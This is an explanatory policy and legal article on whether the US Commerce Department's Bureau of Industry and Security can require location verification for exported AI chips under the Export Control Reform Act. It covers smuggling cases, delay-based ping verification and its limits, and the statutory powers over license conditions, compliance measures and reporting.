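# Can the US Commerce Department Require Location Verification for AI Chips Without a New Law?

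## How AI chip exports are controlled and how a chip's location can be checked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used these rules to restrict where the most powerful AI chips may go, mainly because of concerns about China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia.

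Export controls apply mostly before a chip ships, and it is much harder for BIS to see what happens to the chip afterwards. "Location verification" means any method of checking that an exported chip is in its approved place. Some methods are long established, such as physical inspection, while others rely on the chip responding to a signal. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would order Commerce to require such checks on exported AI chips, though Commerce may already have the power to do so.

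### When a chip needs a license

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as a Malaysian distributor handing its servers to another company in Malaysia. US controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A Malaysian firm that lawfully bought GPUs needs BIS's permission to resell them to a buyer in Shenzhen, just as Nvidia would, because the resale is a reexport. BIS also claims authority over many chips that never enter the United States, because they were made using US technology or software. This matters a lot for Nvidia, whose chips are mostly made in Taiwan.

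Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The EAR sort items by control number, and high-performance AI chips fall under 3A090 and 4A090 (roughly, chips and the computers that contain them), as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes. The main test for 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard data center GPU of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. When BIS revised the rules in October 2023, it set the main threshold at 4,800.

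The list of restricted destinations has changed over time. In 2022 the controls covered China and a few other countries under US arms embargoes, which the EAR list as Country Group D:5. By January 2025, BIS had extended some form of restriction to all but 18 countries, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule behind that last expansion. License requirements can also depend on who owns the buyer. Under the 2023 rules, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country can need a license when other buyers in that country do not.

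An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Other shipments need no individual license, either because the destination does not require one or because they qualify for a license exception, which waives the license if the exporter meets stated terms. In every case, the government assesses the buyer using what it can learn before the chips leave. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, reports that export control officials have no reliable way to determine where chips are running.

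### How chips go astray after a lawful sale

Diversion means moving goods to a place or user that the rules forbid, often after selling them to one that the rules permit. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into data center racks. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. A seller who screens buyers carefully can still miss diversion, because the first sale is lawful and its paperwork may be in order.

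On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against three people in a smuggling case involving Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Senate Banking Committee cites the department's release, and Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026) summarized the indictment the next day in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro employees, including a co-founder, smuggled billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China through a shell company. To get past auditors, the accused allegedly built dummy servers, loosened the labels on the real ones with hair dryers, and moved those labels to the dummies. An auditor who checked serial numbers in person would not have noticed the swap.

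The Justice Department announced an earlier case, "Operation Gatekeeper", in December 2025. A ring had bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers and removed the manufacturer's labels before trying to ship the chips to China.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned cloud business, is less clear. According to Cotton's letter, the company has imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and is under investigation for possible export violations. Nobody has shown publicly how much of that hardware, if any, went to China. Megaspeed disputes the reports about it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating.

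The total size of the smuggling trade is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) put it at tens of thousands of chips a year. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, found in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through transshipment in Southeast Asia and purchases by universities. Nvidia has called the amounts insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

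### Inspection, attestation and timing

The oldest way to check a chip's location is an on-site audit, in which an inspector from the government, the seller or an outside firm visits the data center and compares the hardware with the records. An audit needs no special technology and works where the machines have no internet connection. But it takes people and travel, and it shows only what was there on the day of the visit. If the Super Micro allegations are right, it can also fail when the inspector relies on a sticker to identify the hardware. In a more thorough audit, the inspector would have the machines run a program or would read the identity that the manufacturer built into each chip.

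A second approach relies on attestation by a trusted operator. The company that runs the data center declares where its chips are, keeps records and accepts legal liability for false statements. This may be enough for a large cloud company with a reputation and US business to lose, but a shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to fear the penalty.

("Attestation" has a technical sense as well, which is easy to confuse with this one. A modern GPU holds a secret cryptographic key, and it can use that key to sign a message, which proves that the message came from that particular chip. A signature of this kind establishes identity. It does not establish location unless something else ties the chip to a place.)

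GPS is a poor way to check a chip's location. Satellite signals often do not reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS reports that anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that read nearby cell towers or wifi routers have similar weaknesses. IAPS therefore favors ping-based verification, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the time the answer takes to come back limits how far away the chip can be. This is far less precise than GPS, with errors that IAPS estimates at 10 km to 1,000 km depending on the method, but it is much harder to cheat.

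All of these methods check where a chip is. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats checking who has the chip and what they are doing with it as separate kinds of verification. The difference matters because a Chinese company can rent time on a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. A location check would not detect this, since the chip never moves.

### How the timing works

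Suppose a trusted server stands in Singapore and a customer claims to be running a GPU nearby. The server sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from the right chip and isn't a replay of an old one. It also measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance is

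distance ≤ 200 km/ms × (round-trip time ÷ 2).

If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km/ms × 2.5 ms = 500 km from the server in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther still, so the chip is not in mainland China.

This example leaves a wide margin, because any reply faster than about 19 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and the mainland. Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, since cables bend, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign, but these delays only make the chip look farther away than it is. A cheater can only add delay. A decoy box in Singapore that relayed each challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen would still have to wait for the signal to travel there and back. Even if the signal traveled by radio the whole way, at the full speed of light,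 a chip that replied in 5 milliseconds could be at most 750 km away.

IAPS raises a concern about "dark fiber", private cable free of ordinary internet congestion. Some methods estimate location from typical internet delays, and an adversary with an unusually fast line could fool them. The strict bound above still holds, because it already assumes the fastest possible fiber. That assumption enlarges the circle on the map where the chip could be, so the method needs more servers in more places to compensate.

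The 5-millisecond reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore, let alone in a particular building, because a 500 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip is outside China when it is far from the border, but doing so is harder near the border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from Chinese territory, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, which in practice means putting the server close to the data center.

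### When no reply comes

A valid, fast reply is strong evidence of where the chip was at that moment. A slow reply is weak evidence because the chip may be in China or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested link. A missing reply does not by itself prove diversion, since the chip may be switched off, broken, or still in a crate, or a firewall may be blocking the signal. Timing shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and smugglers often move them at that stage. Some data centers have no outside connection for security reasons unrelated to China, and these would need inspection instead.

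Investigators can still learn from chips that don't respond. IAPS suggests looking for chips that used to report and then stopped, or whose response delay suddenly changed. One unresponsive GPU means very little, but if a newly founded company bought 5,000 and none has ever responded, BIS would have a good idea of where to send an inspector. Whether a failure to respond has legal consequences depends on the terms of the sale. If the buyer had to keep the chips responding, the failure could be a violation even if nobody knows where the chips are.

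Tampering is the other general limit. The scheme depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could install it in a device near the server and answer every challenge from there while the GPU ran in Shenzhen. Attackers might also alter the software that handles the exchange. Extracting keys from thousands of chips is much harder than peeling off labels with a hair dryer, and IAPS expects that delay-based checks would deter most smugglers, though perhaps not a determined state.

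### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has argued that the technology is not ready. Transformer reports that in July 2025, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act. They called its geolocation methods untested and wanted a full technical review before Congress required anything. In March 2026, the SIA described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

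Developers have run working prototypes of delay-based verification on Nvidia H100 chips, with rented Google cloud servers as the fixed points. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, cites these prototypes and Nvidia's own statement that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop." It also calls the associations' argument circular, because they want validation at global scale before any mandate, but without a mandate nobody has much reason to deploy at that scale. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips.

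These examples do not fully answer the associations. Google controls its own data centers and has no motive to deceive itself, and a demonstration with cooperative owners does not test what happens when the owner is a smuggler. The estimated costs, at least, are small relative to the value of the chips. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a pure-software system would probably cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, was for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting servers might reduce that.

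In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software for customers to monitor their GPUs, Fleet Intelligence, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

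Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could implement the bill's location requirements. The magazine published his account on November 12, 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays it. Foster recalled the representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," and added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so the claim rests on the recollection of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

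On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out GPU capacity, to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Bloomberg described the move as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

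This makes it hard to argue that location reporting is infeasible, but it is not yet known whether it works against owners who try to cheat. Nvidia has not announced a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for operators that refuse. Voltgrid News, citing the technology site Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That would exclude the older H100s, which the independent demonstrations used. The requirement is also Nvidia's own sales policy, which the company can change.

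Cotton and his House cosponsor, Bill Huizenga, seem to think that Commerce could require location verification now. In a March 2026 letter, they asked the department to begin requiring technical measures against diversion while Congress was still considering their bill. ECRA plainly lets BIS decide which chips may be exported and to where. The legal question is whether it also lets BIS require a chip's owner to be able to show, months after the sale, that the chip is still where BIS approved it to go, and if so, through what instrument. BIS might write the duty into individual licenses, make it a condition of a license exception, require it of buyers who want advance approval as trusted customers, or impose it on every exporter by a general rule.

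## What the Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to require

ECRA contains no provision on tracking chips or verifying where they are, but it gives Commerce broad powers over exports, several of which could support a location requirement. BIS would have the strongest legal case if it wrote the requirement into a license, and the weakest if it ordered manufacturers to build location verification into every chip they make.

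The main powers are in 50 U.S.C. 4812 and 4813. In § 4812, Congress directed the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States," whether by Americans or foreigners. In § 4813(a), Congress listed sixteen things that the Secretary of Commerce "shall" do to carry this out, and BIS does most of this work on the Secretary's behalf. Some of these duties are narrow, such as appointing advisory committees, but others are so general that their limits are hard to determine.

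### Conditions on licenses and exceptions

Section 4813(a)(5) gives Commerce its most direct authority. It lets the Secretary require licenses "or other authorizations" for controlled exports, and this expressly includes "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" in connection with those licenses and authorizations. The Secretary may also suspend or revoke a license.

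Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 1,700 H100s to a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. BIS could approve the sale on condition that each GPU responds to a timed challenge from a Singapore server every week, and that the operator reports any GPU that stops responding. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, § 4819, makes it unlawful to violate either the Act or a license. An operator bound by the condition would therefore break the law by disconnecting the GPUs, even if they never left Johor. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. rebuilding.tech values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, which would make the maximum penalty $85 million.

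Congress did not restrict the subject matter of these conditions, except that they must relate to a license or other authorization. BIS already attaches terms that reach well beyond the shipment itself. In January 2026, it set terms for selling certain advanced chips to China and Macau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists several, including a certification that the order will not delay US customers' orders and a cap on shipments at 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers. A duty to show where the exported chip is seems much more closely related to the export than these terms, which concern the exporter's other customers.

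Under § 4813(a)(5), BIS can impose the condition only where an export needs a license. If a chip can go to Poland without one, BIS must first impose a license requirement, either by regulation or, under § 4813(a)(15), by notifying a particular company. BIS has used individual notice for AI chips. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to an Nvidia official who spoke to Reuters, Commerce informed the company of one license requirement by letter. But requiring licenses for a new group of countries is a much bigger step than adding a condition to licenses that exporters already need.

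Commerce could also use license exceptions. Under § 4813(a)(14), the Secretary creates exceptions to licensing requirements "as warranted" to further the Act's objectives. BIS could waive the license requirement for chips whose location can be verified and keep it for the rest. The text supports this almost as directly as it supports a license condition, and an exporter who disliked the terms could still apply for a license. The Act does not say that exceptions may have conditions, but the power to create exceptions implies it, because an exception that everyone could use on any terms would amount to repealing the license requirement.

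### Compliance measures

The Secretary must also "require measures for compliance with the export controls" under § 4813(a)(7). This power does not depend on a license, so BIS could use it in a rule that covers all exporters of AI chips. The provision would easily cover a requirement that exporters audit their customers' data centers, or that they collect location reports and investigate the gaps.

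A feature inside the chip is harder to fit under § 4813(a)(7). Nvidia complies with the controls when it ships to a permitted buyer and has no reason to suspect diversion. If the buyer later sends the chips to Shenzhen, the buyer violates the controls. A built-in location check would therefore mostly make other people comply. Congress did not limit the provision to measures for a company's own compliance, so it can be read to cover such a check. Still, its wording more naturally describes what a company does to keep itself within the law, such as screening customers and keeping records.

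An exporter could also argue that Congress wanted companies' export control programs to remain voluntary. In the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, § 4820, Congress encouraged the Secretary to publish "best practices" guidelines to help companies develop such programs "on a voluntary basis." This argument isn't very strong, because the guidelines are meant to help companies comply with BIS's regulations, and a provision for voluntary advice doesn't limit what those regulations may require.

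### Information and identification

Under § 4813(a)(8), the Secretary may demand from US and foreign persons any information "necessary to carry out this subchapter." Section 4820(a)(2) adds the power to obtain books, records and "any other information" from anyone subject to the Act. BIS regulations give that power to the bureau's enforcement officers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Regulations Updated* notes that people outside the United States must also produce the records the EAR require them to keep.

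A chip's location is plainly information, and it bears on whether someone has reexported the chip without permission. The Act's text therefore directly supports two demands. BIS could require the Johor operator to report each quarter the serial number and building of every GPU it holds. If the operator already runs software that records location, as users of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence do, BIS could also ask for those records.

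If the GPU cannot produce a signed location report, however, the owner does not have the information that BIS wants, and BIS would be ordering someone to build a machine that generates it. BIS could reply that record-keeping rules always make companies create records they would not otherwise have. That is a good reply for an inventory or an audit, but it seems weak for a change to hardware.

Section 4820(i) requires BIS to design reporting requirements to reduce their cost, as far as effective enforcement allows, and to revise them as information technology develops. An automated signal that replaces a paper inventory fits that instruction rather well. Section 4820(h) protects information that BIS obtains through a reporting requirement from public disclosure, unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. This partly addresses the concern that location reports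 would reveal customers' data centers to competitors, but it does not protect data that Nvidia or another company holds.

Section 4813(a)(9) is the power that applies most directly to the physical chip. It directs the Secretary to require, "to the extent feasible, identification of items subject to controls" to make enforcement easier. Items are traditionally identified on paper or with a label, but the Super Micro allegations suggest that this can fail badly. BIS could reasonably conclude that identifying a GPU now means reading the cryptographic identity inside it.

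Ping-based verification identifies a chip by its signature but also times its reply, and Section 4813(a)(9) supports the signature much better than the timing. The phrase "to the extent feasible" also gives the industry's technical objections some legal weight, because BIS would have to be prepared to explain why the method works on the chips its rule covers. Nvidia reportedly supports signed reports only on its newer generations, so a rule that also covered H100s would be harder to defend under Section 4813(a)(9).

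### Monitoring and other necessary action

Under § 4813(a)(11), the Secretary is to "monitor shipments and other means of transfer." Because this duty falls on the Secretary, the provision allows BIS to run ping servers or send inspectors but does not by itself oblige anyone to keep a chip connected. To require that, BIS would have to combine it with a license condition, a compliance rule or a demand for information.

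Other provisions of the Act make it hard to argue that BIS's interest in a GPU ends once it has been delivered and installed in a rack. Section 4820(a)(7) authorizes "post-shipment verifications," which are checks on goods that have already arrived. Section 4814(b)(2)(E) provides for policies on "end-use monitoring" of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. In § 4811(9), part of the policy statement that opens the Act's export control provisions, Congress declared that enforcement requires "robust capabilities in monitoring."

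BIS has not always used the power well. Salehi (2026), a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, describes a recent audit in which Commerce's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong. This failure of practice has little bearing on BIS's legal authority, but it does give the agency a reason to look for checks that need fewer inspectors.

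The last item on the list, § 4813(a)(16), is a catch-all that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter," provided that no other law forbids it. No law appears to prohibit location checks on exported chips as such, so the dispute would be over the meaning of "necessary." A mandate for ping-based verification would probably qualify if the word means useful and suited to the purpose, but probably not if it means indispensable, since BIS can also inspect data centers in person. Even under the broader reading, the catch-all is better suited to filling gaps than to supporting a major program alone, and courts are often reluctant to find large powers in general language.

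### Transfers and products

The case for BIS's authority rests on these paragraphs taken together. Congress told the President to control reexports, which by definition happen after a chip has reached its first foreign destination. BIS cannot enforce a ban on moving GPUs from Johor to Shenzhen if it has no way to learn whether they are still in Johor. Congress gave BIS power to set conditions, demand information and require compliance measures, without prescribing a method for any of them. The Act doesn't mention location verification, serial-number inventories or audits by outside firms, but few people would say that this prevents BIS from requiring inventories or audits.

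BIS's power to refuse a license strengthens the argument. If it may reject the Johor sale because the GPUs are likely to end up in China, it would be odd if it could not approve the sale on terms that reduce that risk. (This reasoning has limits. It would not justify a condition that had nothing to do with the risk, and it doesn't help where BIS has no license to refuse.)

The counterargument is that Congress gave BIS power over transfers but not over product design. The Act's controls apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Where Congress wanted to reach other activities, it listed them. Section 4812(a)(2) covers the activities of US persons relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and a few similar subjects, including foreign military and intelligence services. Designing a commercial GPU in California is not on that list. The word "design"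 appears only once in § 4813, in a subsection on support for weapons and related facilities. On this view, an order to put a location feature in a chip is a product standard, which BIS does not set.

ECRA contains nothing as explicit as an earlier law on computer exports or a recent proposal on chips. In the late 1990s, Congress provided for post-shipment verifications of computers exported to certain countries, with an annual report to Congress listing each item, its destination and its date of export. That provision is still in the notes to the U.S. Code. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) would have directed Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism that permits location verification" before covered chips go abroad.

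The force of this argument depends on what BIS orders. BIS could leave chip design to Nvidia and decide only which designs may be exported without a license. Export controls already work this way. A chip with a TPP of 4,900 faces restrictions that a chip with a TPP of 4,700 may avoid, so manufacturers have good reason to consider the threshold when designing products. BIS keeps the list of controlled items under § 4813(a)(1), which does not prevent it from describing items by their security features as well as their speed. A rule requiring a license to send chips without location verification to Malaysia is a control on transfers, even though its purpose is to change the product.

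The objection still applies in at least two situations. First, BIS could not use its power over exports to require the feature in GPUs that a manufacturer makes and sells only within the United States. (Manufacturers might choose to include it in all their chips anyway, to avoid producing two versions.) Second, the objection applies to chips that are already abroad.

Suppose a company in Johor bought its GPUs two years ago with no location condition, and still owns them and uses them for the same purpose in the same place. Under the definitions at the start of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, this is not a transfer of any kind, because the chips have not changed country, user or use. BIS could use its power to obtain information to ask the company where the GPUs are. But a rule that made it unlawful to keep running them without location verification would regulate use, and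 it is hard to find a basis for that in the powers over transfers.

The same definitions also affect how precise a location requirement can be. If the Johor company moves its GPUs to its own building in Kuala Lumpur and uses them as before, there is no in-country transfer. BIS could still use a license condition to tie the chips to one address. Without such a condition, the relevant question under ECRA is whether the chips have left Malaysia or changed hands or purpose. Ping-based verification can often determine whether they have left the country, but it doesn't help with the rest.

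### Weighing the economic effects

Opponents of a mandate could also rely on the policy statement in § 4811 of the U.S. Code. Under its first paragraph, the United States should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. The third paragraph links national security to American leadership in technology and calls for controls that avoid harming that leadership. Under the eleventh, the government may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the first ten.

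The more workable reading of the eleventh paragraph is that BIS must consider the objectives together and may not pursue one while ignoring the others. A literal reading would block almost everything BIS does, because the objectives include promoting human rights, helping NATO forces work together and strengthening the defense industrial base, and very few export rules serve all three. On the more workable reading, BIS must seriously consider the costs of a location rule and weigh them against its benefits, including the monitoring capabilities in the ninth paragraph.

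Whether location verification helps or hurts American companies depends on what BIS would do without it. If BIS would let the chips go without conditions, a new requirement adds cost, and some buyers might turn to foreign suppliers. If BIS would approve the sale only with verification, the requirement helps the exporter, and the economic paragraphs might then favor location checks over broader bans. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, makes a similar argument as a matter of policy in his 2025 memo for rebuilding.tech, writing that blanket restrictions weaken American firms and encourage buyers to look elsewhere, while restrictions that vary with a chip's security features could preserve access to foreign markets.

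The direct costs look modest. Even the higher IAPS estimate, $12.5 million a year for servers, is less than a third of the value of the 1,700 GPUs in the Johor example. But that estimate excludes the costs of redesigning chips and supporting customers, as well as sales lost because buyers distrust the feature. In a careful rule, BIS would estimate those costs too, or explain why it could not.

The Act also bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application (§ 4815(c)). BIS could probably still make exporters pay for their own verification as a cost of compliance. It would have more trouble adding a charge to each application to fund a network of government servers, so that network would need money from Congress or from companies that agreed to run it.

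### Chips made abroad

A GPU shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Johor never enters the United States, so it is not obvious why American law should apply to it. The Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States," but Congress did not define that phrase in the Act.

BIS's foreign direct product rules apply the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a GPU made in Taiwan falls under one of these rules, sending it from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a reexport. If that reexport needs a license, BIS can attach a location condition to the license, as it could for a shipment from California.

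These rules are older than ECRA. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces the idea to the Cold War. BIS revived it in 2013 and 2014 for military and satellite products, then applied a version to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2020 and another to advanced chips and computing for China in October 2022.

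Congress has accepted the use of a foreign direct product rule at least once. BIS added one for Iran in February 2023, and in April 2024 Congress enacted its own, borrowing several definitions from BIS's regulations. The more natural inference seems to be that Congress knew what BIS was doing and built on it, although an opponent might say this shows Congress legislating when it wants to reach foreign-made goods. The law covers only Iran and does not endorse every use that BIS might make of such rules.

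### Owners who were not part of the original sale

If the Johor company goes bankrupt and a liquidator sells its GPUs to another Malaysian firm, the sale changes the end user and is therefore an in-country transfer. If BIS requires a license for such transfers, it can impose the location condition on each new owner, even one that has never dealt with Nvidia or BIS. The power in § 4813(a)(5) expressly extends to foreign persons.

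A condition in the first license is less certain to bind the second owner automatically. Section 4819 makes it unlawful for any person to fail to do what a license requires, but a court would still ask whether the requirement applied to the second owner. BIS could avoid the problem by requiring the first buyer to get approval for any resale and to pass the license terms on to the next owner.

50 U.S.C. § 4819 prohibits, among other acts, buying, concealing, storing, using, selling or transporting an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A buyer in Shenzhen who knows that chips were smuggled could therefore violate American law without having exported anything. BIS can use this provision to pursue later holders of smuggled chips, but it does not create a general duty for innocent holders to report where their chips are.

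BIS can also base license requirements on who the recipient is. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance on companies headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country such as China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement for advanced chips applies to these companies anywhere in the world. According to Quartz, the guidance does not require data center operators to stop using or storing chips that these companies already had. This fits the distinction between controlling a new transfer and controlling continued use, although BIS may also have had practical reasons.

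Even where BIS has legal authority, companies abroad may not comply. BIS can conduct post-shipment checks abroad, but a shell company with no American assets may ignore a demand for records. BIS's main leverage over such a company is its power to restrict future supply by refusing new licenses or adding the company to the Entity List. That threat matters to a cloud provider that buys new GPUs every year, but it has very little effect on a company that smugglers set up for a single purchase.

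### Who has argued that BIS has the authority

The Senate subcommittee's staff made the fullest published argument that BIS has more power than it uses. They concluded in December 2024 that BIS could require semiconductor companies to include specific elements in their compliance programs and submit to regular reviews, but that it had "simply chosen not to do so." From fiscal year 2022 to May 2024, BIS reviewed only four export control plans from semiconductor-related companies. The staff recommended mandatory program components and periodic reviews by outside entities.

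According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, BIS officials acknowledged in two briefings in June and July 2024 that no legal constraint forced them to rely on voluntary cooperation. They preferred voluntary cooperation because they thought it worked better than a regulation that would have to suit both manufacturers and distributors. An agency has some interest in describing its own powers broadly, but the admission is more credible because these officials were explaining why they had not used theirs.

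The report is still only indirect evidence on location verification, because the staff were writing about compliance programs and diversion to Russia and China, and did not address whether BIS could require a chip to report its location. If BIS can make an exporter adopt a compliance program, it can very likely require the program to include customer audits and location records. The report does not include the further argument needed to show that BIS could mandate a hardware feature.

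Burga's memo addresses location verification directly. He writes that making export restrictions depend on a chip's security features is "within BIS's authorities," and he cites BIS's power under ECRA to set license conditions. He does not analyze the statute paragraph by paragraph, so the memo is more useful as evidence that a policy specialist sees no legal obstacle than as a legal argument. Burga warns that a blanket requirement to modify every exported chip could backfire because many security features are not ready. He considers such a requirement reasonable for delay-based location verification, since advanced chips already have what it needs.

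BIS has also acted on this view. In January 2025, it made one kind of advance approval for foreign data centers depend on the buyer's ability to verify that chips had not left the approved country. The provision was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office later found that this announcement was also a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress (Holland & Knight 2026). The January provision shows how BIS's lawyers read ECRA at the time, but a court might disagree with them.

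Published arguments that BIS lacks the authority are hard to find. The trade associations that oppose the Chip Security Act have focused on whether the technology works. They may also have had little reason to question BIS's authority, since the bill would give Commerce an explicit mandate. If BIS imposed a location requirement under ECRA, opponents would probably soon make the argument about transfers and product design.

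The Chip Security Act is weak evidence about the limits of existing law, because legislators may want a statute either when an agency lacks authority or when it has authority and has not used it. Congress enacted its Iran rule a year after BIS had written one, and Cotton and Huizenga asked Commerce to act on chip diversion while their own bill was still pending.

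## Location checks as a condition of an export license

A license condition is the most direct way for BIS to require location verification, because BIS would not have to change any regulation. It could write the requirement into the next license it grants for AI chips, after consulting the other departments that review the application.

### How a condition gets into a license

Part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, sets out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles license applications. The exporter's application describes the chips, the parties and the intended use. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS approves it, returns it, asks for more information, refers it to other departments or gives notice that it intends to deny it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval,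 approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats a department that doesn't respond as having no objection. The Defense Department, as well as BIS, could therefore propose a location check as a condition of the license.

If the departments disagree, the chair of the interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that loses has five days to appeal to a more senior committee. After that it can appeal to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for a decision or a referral to the President, but some steps don't count toward that limit. These include pre-license checks, in which officials establish who the buyer is and whether it is reliable, and the time an applicant takes to consider proposed conditions.

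Applicants can negotiate these conditions. *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, a February 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard, cites a former Commerce official on the usual practice. Commerce circulates a draft license with proposed conditions to the other departments. Once they agree, it may send the conditions to the applicant and ask whether the company can accept them. Any changes the applicant suggests go back to the departments. An exporter could point out at this stage, for instance, that its older GPUs cannot produce signed location reports.

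If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plans to refuse an export license, it must tell the applicant what changes or restrictions, if any, would lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. BIS could therefore tell the applicant that it will approve the sale only with location verification.

It is less clear how much influence the other departments have in practice. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report from The Information, based on two people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, in some cases told staff to approve chip exports to China over other departments' objections. That would not necessarily break the rules, since the Operating Committee's chair may decide against a department, which can then appeal. But it suggests that a location condition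 is unlikely to be imposed if BIS's leadership doesn't want one.

### What the condition adds

The Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes license conditions from "riders," which only explain or remind. According to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a condition is a requirement on the parties named in the license, and breaking it violates the Export Administration Regulations. A sentence encouraging the buyer to use location software would be a rider, so the buyer could ignore it.

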